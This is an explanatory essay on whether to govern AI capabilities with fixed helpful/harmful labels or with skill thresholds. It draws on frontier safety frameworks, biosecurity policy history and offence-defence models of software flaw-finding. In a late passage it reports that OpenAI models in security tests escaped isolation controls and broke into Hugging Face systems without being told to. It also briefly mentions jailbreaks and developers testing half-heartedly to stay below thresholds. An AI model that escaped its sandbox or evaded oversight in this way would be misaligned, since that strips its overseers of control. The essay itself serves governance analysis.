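# Thresholds or Fixed Labels: How to Classify AI Capabilities by Risk

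## What is being classified, and the two ways to do it

An AI capability is something an AI system can do when a competent person prompts it and gives it suitable tools. Examples include translating a contract and finding flaws in software. A few capabilities could help someone cause a catastrophe. Since 2023, AI companies, followed by some governments, have written rules about what a developer must do when a system has these capabilities. Writing such rules requires classifying capabilities, which means deciding which ones call for precautions and whether they always do or only once a system is good enough at them.

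There are two ways to classify an AI capability by risk. A fixed label marks a kind of skill as "helpful" or "harmful" regardless of how good a given system is at it. A capability threshold is a stated level of skill at which specified safeguards, or a specified argument for safety, become mandatory. For example, a fixed label puts finding software flaws in one category for all systems. With a threshold, a system that spots the mistakes in a student's programming homework needs no special treatment, but a system that can break into a well-defended bank's network on its own does.

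### Differential technological development

The wish to sort AI capabilities comes from an older idea called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that bans are weak. If a technology promises large profits and needs no rare materials or huge factories, some country or company will probably build it despite any treaty, and with something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast each technology develops and which arrives first than over whether it gets built. He concluded that they should push vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of the means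 of making biological weapons. Bostrom counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them first.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restated the idea for research funders and regulators. Its model case is climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission energy as well as restricting coal and oil. The paper sorts technologies into four categories. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause it. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the risky technology, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less danger.

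All of this depends on knowing in advance which category a technology belongs to, and people often can't know. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who studied surfaces that do not reflect radar in the 1960s. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology (a nuclear bomb would predictably be more destructive than a chemical one), when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Prediction is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have both good and bad effects that are hard to foresee.

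A funder can pay for a vaccine and refuse to pay for a pathogen because they are separate objects. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and a large model combines thousands of skills in one object. Training that improves its programming is likely to improve its ability to find flaws too. Sandberg sensibly advises that methods for making AI safe should arrive before very powerful systems do, but this doesn't help a developer whose model has just become much better at reading other people's source code. To apply differential development inside a single model, the developer needs a smaller unit than "AI", and the natural one is the capability.

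Even then, one capability can fall on both sides. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) says that AI lets defenders find and fix security flaws at a previously impossible scale, and that the same capabilities help criminals exploit them. Bostrom's test might therefore classify flaw-finding as neutral. But the balance between attackers and defenders could easily shift as systems improve, and a fixed label would not reflect that change.

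### The basic terms, with one example

Most software contains flaws that let an outsider do things its makers never intended. Code that takes advantage of such a flaw is called an exploit. A flaw the makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it.

The definition of a capability includes the prompting and the tools because both affect what a model can do. A model that finds few software flaws in a plain chat window may find many once it can run programs and read error messages. A model that declines to write exploits may still have the capability to write them. Users can often get around refusals with contrived prompts, known as jailbreaks, and anyone who steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can train the refusals away.

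A threat model is a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI. For example, a small criminal gang with ordinary programming skills might ask an AI system to find a zero-day vulnerability in hospital software and write an exploit for it, then use the exploit to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. The gang already knows how to demand a ransom but needs the AI to find the vulnerability and write the exploit, so those are the capabilities a developer should test for.

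Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI than without it. Suppose 100 people of modest skill try to break into a test network, and 5 succeed working alone while 35 succeed with an unrestricted AI system. The uplift is 30 successes per 100 attempts.

Safeguards keep a capability from turning into harm: training the model to refuse, limiting who has access, monitoring use, and guarding the weights against theft. Suppose the safeguards on this system keep 90 of the 100 people from getting any useful help. Those 90 succeed at the old rate of 5%, which gives 4.5 break-ins on average, and the 10 who get through succeed at 35%, which gives 3.5. The total is 8, so the remaining uplift is 3 per hundred, even though the system's capability has not changed. Whether 3 is tolerable depends on the threat model, meaning how many people would try and whether they would attack a shop's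 website or a power grid.

### The if-then form

A threshold pairs a capability with the risk mitigations it requires. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the standard statement of it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): once a model has some dangerous capability, X, its developer must have a matching set of protections, Y, and will delay release or further development if it needs more time to prepare them.

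In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

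OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold for finding and exploiting software flaws. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

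A framework has to specify both capability levels and the mitigations they require. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's first framework defined its levels but left the company to choose mitigations case by case. Such a framework commits the company to noticing a capability but to little action afterward.

Thresholds appeal to developers and policymakers because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous systems next year can sign it expecting the safeguards to arrive soon, while someone who thinks such systems will never arrive expects to pay for little more than some testing. Thresholds also give testers a definite question to answer and security teams something to plan towards. However, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. After two and a half years of working with thresholds, Anthropic (2026), the developer of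 the Claude models, reported that preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models had come close to some of them, and the company could not say for certain whether they had crossed them.

A fixed label has the same form but leaves out the level of skill. The label "harmful" sets the threshold at zero, so the safeguards apply if the system can find any flaws at all. Nearly every model that can write code can find some, so the developer would have to restrict nearly all of them or weaken the safeguards until they hardly mattered. The label "helpful" sets no threshold, so the safeguards never apply, however skilled the system is.

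### From one company's policy to law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked out the basic idea for these policies, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them used capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others that had signed the Seoul pledge but published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds,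 and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still maps thresholds to mitigations, but it separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redoing its framework too. So thresholds are now the norm among leading developers, though the quality varies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that its graders judged the updated frameworks of five leading companies to "have weak teeth", in part because some lack numerical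 thresholds or truly independent audits.

### Kind, strength and remaining risk

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what kind of skill a capability is, how strong the system is at it, and how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. The first question requires a threat model, and the second requires testing. The third requires an argument that covers the safeguards, the likely attackers and the setting in which people use the system.

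OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why these questions need separate answers. The kind of skill is cybersecurity, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was strong enough at it to meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later the company released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The release doesn't prove that the capability is harmless. Meeting the threshold meant that OpenAI owed stronger safeguards, but "Critical" is not a verdict on risk, because it doesn't establish whether the safeguards OpenAI built are good enough.

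The frameworks have sometimes blurred the difference. OpenAI's first one allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or below after mitigations, so a single score had to reflect both how capable the model was and how well the company had contained it. Under the second version, OpenAI sets thresholds on capability and then assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In the excerpts that METR reproduces from Microsoft's framework, a model falls in the lowest class for weapons risk if it "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. Read literally, that would put a highly capable model that refuses to answer in the same class as one that lacks the knowledge, until someone found a jailbreak that got the capable model to answer.

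Skill alone does not determine the risk either. A flaw-finder with an administrator's password poses more risk than an equally skilled one with no network connection. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels in these policies as a proxy for risk, and a proxy can miss factors that affect the risk. Anthropic's current table allows for this in its row on AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, where the threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and how much access it has.

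### The decisions, in order

Classifying a capability requires seven decisions, and their order matters because each depends on the ones before it.

1. Which threat model is the worry, and which capability does it depend on?
2. Will a fixed label do for that capability, or does the level of skill matter?
3. If the level matters, what exactly is the threshold, in words that a tester can check?
4. How many thresholds should there be, and which safeguards does each one require? The range of skill between one threshold and the next is a tier.
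5. How far below a threshold should closer study begin? That earlier, easier-to-measure mark is an alert threshold, and the distance from it to the real threshold is the buffer.
6. What happens when the tests cannot settle whether a system is over the line? One answer is precautionary classification, which means treating the system as over the line because nobody can rule it out.
7. Who may change a threshold later, and on what evidence?

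## When a fixed helpful or harmful label is enough

Fixed labels take much less work to apply than thresholds, because somebody only has to recognise the kind of skill instead of measuring how good a system is, which is often hard. For some decisions, a funder or regulator has no reason to build anything more elaborate than a label.

### What labels do well

A fixed label can be applied without testing. A grant officer who reads "tool for screening DNA orders" on an application can sort it in a minute. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for finding flaws, a developer needs practice networks, skilled testers and a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, and may still end up unsure, as Anthropic did.

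Labels also work before a capability exists. Someone deciding which research to pay for over the next five years has no system to test yet. Sandbrink and colleagues proposed that governments and philanthropists use their categories to set such research priorities. Diplomats have also banned a kind of weapon in advance, with a 1995 United Nations protocol that prohibits laser weapons meant to blind people. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross welcoming it as the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that a weapon of military interest was banned before anyone used it in battle. Interest in such weapons appears low, although lasers that only dazzle people, or that blind sensors, may partly get around the ban.

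Other bans in Sandberg's survey failed. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading abroad, but code was too easy to copy and send. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces the ban. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, but many people want it, and a finished model's weights are as easy to copy as encryption code was. So banning an AI capability outright is much harder than banning a laser. Labels on research funding are more likely to work, because researchers mostly work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law and depend on grants.

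Outsiders can understand and check a label. A legislator or journalist can read a list of restricted skills and see whether a project involves any of them, whereas checking a claim about a threshold requires access to the model and the test results. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, anyone could see the change by comparing two documents.

Finally, a fixed label gives developers no threshold to stay just below. Suppose safeguards become mandatory when a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A developer whose model solves 48 is exempt, and can keep it at 48 by cutting training short or testing half-heartedly. If the label covers all hacking ability, neither tactic avoids the safeguards. Developers can still evade a label by misdescribing a system, for instance by calling one that automates AI research a "coding assistant". But a reviewer can often spot a misleading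 name by reading the project plan, while catching half-hearted testing usually means rerunning the tests.

### The Forethought proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed building international AI policy around labels. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published his essay *International AI projects and differential AI development* on 26 January 2026. He was responding to plans for an international project that would take over all frontier AI development. In these plans, "frontier" often means any training run above a certain amount of computation. He objects that the project would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. He would instead limit the dangerous ones, encourage the helpful ones and permit the rest.

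He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research and development, which includes machine-learning research, engineering and chip design. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of this work. Developers could then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to systems that may be very hard to control. Governments would have little time to respond to new technologies, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. His restricted list also includes other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

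The international project would have a monopoly on training runs that exceed the computation limit and also aim at one of these capabilities. MacAskill offers two ways to enforce this. The first would require companies to get a permit for any run above the limit, which they would receive if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. The second would require no permits, but the law would forbid making a system above the limit that meaningfully improves that automation. He considers permits more restrictive but less risky. He thinks either could work because only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so inspectors could audit models during training or even work inside the companies.

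His list of helpful capabilities has five entries:

- forecasting and strategic foresight
- policy analysis and advice
- ethical deliberation
- finding trades and treaties that benefit every party
- rapid education for decision-makers and the public

MacAskill calls these capabilities "artificial wisdom". They would help people keep up with fast technological change. He would like AI to become superhuman at them, as it already is at chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. Governments could pay for them through grants, prizes, direct development or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Some would be useful even if a rival had them. For example, two hostile countries would both gain if each had an AI that is good at finding mutually beneficial treaties.

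Everything else falls under "permit". MacAskill's example is AI for cancer screening, which benefits society but does little about the risks from other AI. He thinks letting companies keep developing and selling such systems would make the plan easier for industry to accept and give other countries less reason to race. But permitting by default also allows anything the drafters forget. MacAskill lists this among the risks of his approach, and his essay contains an example, since finding software flaws appears on neither list.

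The restricted half of the proposal combines a label with a computation limit, and the word "meaningfully" implies a level of skill without stating one. A reader of the newsletter version commented that a bright line would be difficult to draw and asked for a definition. The essay's answer to this sort of worry is that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. That comparison is less helpful than it seems, because courts usually judge fraud after it has happened, when they can see the victims' losses, while a company needs to know whether an expensive training run is legal before starting it. The encouraged half avoids this problem because a government can fund forecasting tools without deciding how good they have to be.

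Forethought presents the essay as work in progress from a line of research that MacAskill does not plan to continue. In the summary for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he says he is unsure whether the idea is technically feasible.

### Fourteen years of pathogen lists

American rules on dangerous biology show how labels hold up over time. They concern dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results other people could use to do harm. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) contained two lists. One named 15 agents, including Ebola virus, highly pathogenic bird flu, the smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The other described seven types of experiment:

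1. making an agent more harmful
2. defeating immunity or vaccines
3. defeating treatments or detection
4. helping the agent survive or spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. recreating a listed agent that had died out

If a project matched both lists, the funding agency had to judge whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious, widespread harm. If so, the agency worked out precautions with the researchers, such as redesigning the experiment, tightening security or changing how they published. If those were not enough, it could ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, or it could classify the work or withhold funding.

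The lists caught the obvious cases, such as an attempt to make bird flu spread more easily, which matched both lists. They were also simple enough for people to accept. When the White House science office (OSTP) extended the rules to universities and other research institutions, it asked whether to widen their scope. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 18 comments on the question, of which 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured a wider one. The office kept the 15 agents because this kind of oversight was new to many institutions. The government's biosecurity advisers later agreed that the narrow scope had made the system easier to introduce.

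But the lists missed a lot. The report from those advisers, NSABB (2023), notes that the rules did not cover weakened forms of the listed agents, genes taken from them, or experiments done entirely on a computer. The rules also did not cover agents outside the list. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious among mammals. Neither SARS nor MERS was among the 15 agents, and scientists identified MERS only after the list came out.

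Later versions described pathogens instead of naming them. Guidance issued in 2017 applied to any pathogen that researchers expected to make both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. In January 2023 the advisers' working groups reported that the 2012 and 2014 policies had worked as intended, but only for "a small fraction" of life-science research. NSABB called the list-based approach "inherently less adaptive" and recommended reviewing work on any pathogen that could produce one of the seven effects.

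The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2024) combined the two methods. Its first category kept a list, now much longer, and nine types of experiment. Its second covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably in people and make them seriously ill, even if it became so only through the experiment. Research in the second category required a higher level of review. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, the president issued an executive order promising to stop "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous (Gillum, *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, 2025).

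The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and describes the change as a shift to a "risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Those outcomes are nearly the same seven that the government listed in 2012. A commenter had suggested in 2013 that the government drop the agents and keep the outcomes. The labels based on outcomes have thus lasted fourteen years, while the labels for particular agents became outdated. For AI, this suggests labelling what a capability lets people do, such as "makes a virus spread more easily", and leaving out the particular model or technique.

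But without the names, researchers can no longer look up an agent on a list and must predict whether reviewers will think an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. It also reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had exempted the tuberculosis bacterium from its list by name. Work that officials flagged in 2025 stays suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and set up the new reviews, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

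### A test for when a label suffices

A fixed label is enough when three conditions hold.

1. Getting better at the skill moves risk in the same direction at every level that systems are likely to reach.
2. Anyone who wanted to do harm would need this skill itself. If a general ability behind it would serve them just as well, such as programming or scientific reasoning, a label on the skill will miss them.
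3. The label guides what people fund or build, and does not decide whether they release a finished system.

The third condition is there because a funder who backs the wrong project can stop paying next year, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Releasing a general model also releases all its skills, including the ones nobody labelled.

A funder can safely label the screening of DNA orders "helpful" and pay for it. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and an AI system could help them catch disguised requests. Better screening lowers the risk at every level of skill, provided that companies don't use a poor screener in place of a good one. An attacker could misuse the screener by testing disguised orders on it until one got through, but only with access to it, which its maker can control, so whether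 to publish the finished tool is a separate decision.

A fixed "harmful" label is enough in some settings for the ability to design changes that make a virus spread more easily. The risk rises from small to large as the design tool gets stronger. Some microbiologists would dispute the label, because research on altered pathogens can also help with vaccines. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the 2026 ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Still, a funder could reasonably decide that a specialised tool for making viruses more contagious is more dangerous than beneficial at every level of capability, and refuse the grant. The label doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because the same knowledge of virology helps both attackers and vaccine designers.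 The 2026 policy doesn't settle the question even for the specialised tool, since it leaves purely computational research alone unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

The ability to find software flaws meets none of the three conditions for a fixed label. Its effect on risk may change direction as systems improve, and it depends on a general ability to program. Developers also usually face a decision about release, because the skill is part of a general model that they want to sell.

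### Shared abilities

The main objection to labels is that the second failure applies to nearly every skill. A large model's skills share underlying abilities, so developers may be unable to advance helpful skills or hold back harmful ones separately. To forecast wars well, a model needs to reason about evidence, plan searches and weigh explanations, which would also help it do AI research. If the objection is right, a government that funds "artificial wisdom" also funds the restricted skills.

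MacAskill's comparison with chess and Go is only a partial answer. A chess program learns one game with fixed rules, while forecasting requires knowledge of politics, economics, technology and much else. A very good forecaster will therefore probably resemble a general model more than a chess program.

Differential development can work even if skills aren't fully separate, as long as some ways of spending money help the good skill more than the bad one. Suppose a laboratory can spend the same sum in two ways. Training a larger general model raises its score by 10 points on forecasting and 10 points on flaw-finding. Building an archive of old forecasting questions with known answers, along with tools for searching the news, raises forecasting by 6 points and flaw-finding by 1. The second option improves forecasting less, but it adds six points of forecasting for each point of flaw-finding,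 compared with one for the first. A funder who wants forecasting to arrive first should pay for the archive and search tools. In practice, this means spending on data, tools and training for users, and leaving the general model to companies that would build it anyway.

This reply works much better for speeding up helpful skills than for holding back harmful ones. To keep a general model bad at AI research, a developer would probably have to keep it bad at programming and mathematics, which customers pay for. MacAskill would forbid companies from trying to automate AI research, but a company trying only to build an excellent programmer will get much of that skill anyway. He also acknowledges that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by fine-tuning it (giving it a little extra training). He thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities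 in return for the helpful ones. That may be a good trade, but it depends on how strong the dangerous capabilities become, which a fixed label doesn't record.

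## When the level of skill matters more than its kind

An AI system that is weak at finding software flaws mostly helps the people who maintain software. A much stronger one can help attackers more than maintainers, and one that is stronger still might favour maintainers again. The kind of skill is the same at each level, so a fixed label can become wrong within a year as systems improve.

### Flaw-finding, level by level

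This skill could be divided into four levels. At level 1, an AI system sorts known bugs. A popular program may have thousands of unresolved bug reports, and the system groups the duplicates, guesses which bugs are security flaws and moves the urgent ones to the top. This saves maintainers a lot of work. Attackers gain little, because they still have to write the exploits.

At level 2, the system reads source code and points out common mistakes, such as accepting a user's text without checking its length. Maintainers can run it before every release. Attackers can run it too, but people who can exploit such a mistake could usually have found it themselves.

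At level 3, the system finds zero-days in widely used software and writes exploits for them, while a person picks the targets and steps in when it gets stuck. The gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom now has both skills it lacked. Maintainers also find more flaws, but the hospital is no safer until someone writes a fix and hospital staff install it.

At level 4, the system carries out whole attacks on well-defended networks by itself. The gang no longer needs any skilled members, and if it can pay for enough computing power, it can attack hundreds of hospitals at once.

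The effect on risk changes direction because skilled attackers are scarce. Up to level 2, an attack still needs a skilled person, and saving that person some easy work doesn't produce many more attacks. Maintainers, though, usually have more easy work than they can finish, so the same help lets them fix real flaws. From level 3 onwards, the system starts to replace the skilled attacker.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, similarly divides skill at cyber offence into three tiers. The lowest is for systems that give no more help than public resources do, or that assist with known methods of attack. The middle tier begins when a system gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The top tier begins at the Critical threshold, which OpenAI believes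 Astra has reached.

### How investment shifts the balance

Researchers in international security use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Many treat it as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio changes as both sides invest more. Their simplest illustration is a border wall. An attacker can walk through any gap, so a wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one.

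They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a defender's software contains N flaws, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker spends A units and the defender D units, with neither spending more than N. The formula is then:

expected zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws. Because the two sides search independently, the defender has already found a share D/N of them, and only the rest are still zero-days.

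With 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.1 at three units, 2.5 at five, 1.6 at eight and none at ten. At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the defender misses most of what the attacker finds. As effort increases, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few zero-days.

A better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as more effort by both attacker and defender. If the tool raises each side's effective effort from one unit to five, it nearly triples the attacker's supply of zero-days. A further improvement from five to ten eliminates that supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

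They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way if a ship filled the sky with them. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average 1 of 10 missiles gets past 10 interceptors, and 10 of 100 get past 100. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides invest more. So a dangerous skill doesn't necessarily become safe once it is strong enough.

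Flaw-finding may not reach the safe end either. The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but if programmers write flawed code faster than defenders can check it, the defenders never catch up. The formula also counts a flaw as dealt with once the defender finds it, but many organisations run old software for years without installing fixes. However, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this could offset the attacker's early advantage, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

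The formula applies only at skill levels where both sides are searching for unknown flaws, so it doesn't cover sorting known bugs. Over the full range of skill, risk might therefore fall at first, rise through the middle levels and fall again at the top.

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) takes the opposite view. If that holds for AI, most of these effects will be small and thresholds won't achieve much. But a balance that is steady over decades can still shift for a year or two, and those years matter to a developer deciding whether to release a system now.

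The formula shows how much timing could matter. If defenders get a good tool first and put in eight units of effort against the attacker's two, the attacker can expect 0.4 zero-days. With the efforts reversed, the attacker can expect 6.4, which is 16 times as many. In October 2026 OpenAI described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. A developer can use that window by giving vetted defenders a strong system before anyone else gets it, and can use a threshold to decide when to start.

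### Just good enough to use

The middle levels can also be the most dangerous because people misjudge what a system can do. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on three workshops that the research organisation RAND held in 2017, each with 15 to 19 people. They conclude that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works.

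One example is an AI system for tracking mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China rely on because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them. A tracker that obviously doesn't work changes nothing, but one that might work could convince the missiles' owner that it has to fire them before they are destroyed, even if the tracker isn't good enough for a real attack. RAND's calculations suggest that even an attacker who knew exactly where a launcher was would need three large submarine-launched warheads to be confident of destroying it, because the launcher could move during the ten minutes the warheads took to arrive.

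The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period comes right after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. The risk falls later, as the system becomes more reliable or people learn its limits. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, and the same experts disagreed about much else, including whether AI could track the launchers at all. But the pattern probably applies to ordinary software too. For example, a company might dismiss its human security reviewers once a system finds 70% of the flaws they used to find. The company would have been safer with a weaker system, because it would have kept the reviewers, or with a stronger one that was reliable enough to replace them.

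*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also puts the worst case in the middle, this time for war between states. When defence has a large advantage, states can keep the peace with little military spending. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In between, states pay for large armies to deter attack, and the wars that do happen are large. This argument is about the attacker's advantage, not a machine's skill, but it is a separate reason to doubt that danger rises or falls steadily along any scale.

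### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the change in risk from releasing a flaw-finding system at that skill level, and a negative number means less risk. The safeguards are vetting users and monitoring for attacks.

| Level | What the system can do | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts known bugs | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | Points out common mistakes in code | −3 | −2 |
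| 3 | Finds zero-days and writes exploits, with a person's help | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Attacks well-defended networks by itself | +6 | −1 |

At levels 1 and 2, the safeguards make things slightly worse because some maintainers fail the vetting or never apply. At levels 3 and 4, the safeguards keep most attackers out while vetted defenders continue to use the system.

Now suppose a company develops one system at each level and follows the same rule for all four.

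| Rule | Effects at levels 1 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" label, no safeguards | −2, −3, +1, +6 | +2 |
| "Harmful" label, every release blocked | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at level 3 | −2, −3, −1, −1 | −7 |
| Threshold one level late, at level 4 | −2, −3, +1, −1 | −5 |
| Threshold one level early, at level 2 | −2, −2, −1, −1 | −6 |
| Threshold at level 3, but the safeguards fail | −2, −3, +1, +6 | +2 |

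The threshold at level 3 does best because it requires safeguards for strong systems without restricting weak ones. A milder "harmful" label, which requires safeguards at every level instead of blocking releases, would total −5. So most of the gain over the "helpful" label comes from having working safeguards at the highest levels, and less comes from placing the threshold exactly right.

Setting the threshold too late is worse than setting it too early. A threshold one level early loses one point, compared with two points for one level late. The gap is much wider with a two-level error. Starting at level 1 gives a total of −5, while starting above level 4 means the safeguards never apply and the total goes back to +2. With these numbers, a company that doesn't know where the effect changes direction should act early.

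If the safeguards fail, the company gets the same result as it would have under the "helpful" label, but has also paid for all the testing. It usually won't know in advance whether the safeguards will work. Releasing levels 3 and 4 adds −2 to the total if they work and +7 if they fail, while withholding both systems adds nothing. Releasing them is therefore better only if the chance that the safeguards work is above seven in nine, or about 78%. A less confident company should release only levels 1 and 2 and accept a total of −5.

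A threshold also depends on accurate measurement. A company that underrates a system will apply the rules for a lower level, which has the same effect as setting the threshold too high. In 2026, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody told the models to target Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

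OpenAI now requires closer monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitoring increases the computing the company needs by roughly 20%. That increase may be reasonable for a system at level 4, but it would be hard to justify for one that sorts bug reports.

A company's safeguards also do less good if a rival releases an equally strong system without them, because attackers can use that one instead. In this situation, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces it publicly and remains more protective than the rival. In a cybersecurity plan from April 2026, OpenAI wrote that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a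 few American laboratories for long. If so, safeguards on flaw-finding mostly delay attackers, and the delay is more useful if defenders spend it fixing their software.

### A label first, then levels

The worked example started with a skill that someone had already chosen to measure. A developer can't test a system for every skill at every level, so real schemes first use labels to pick out the kinds of skill that deserve attention and then set levels within each kind.

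OpenAI makes the first choice with five criteria, and the risk from a capability has to meet all of them:

1. **Plausible.** There is a believable chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
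4. **Net new.** Without advanced AI, people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using tools like those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI has three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It tests for them before each release the policy covers, and prepares safeguards for when a system reaches a threshold.

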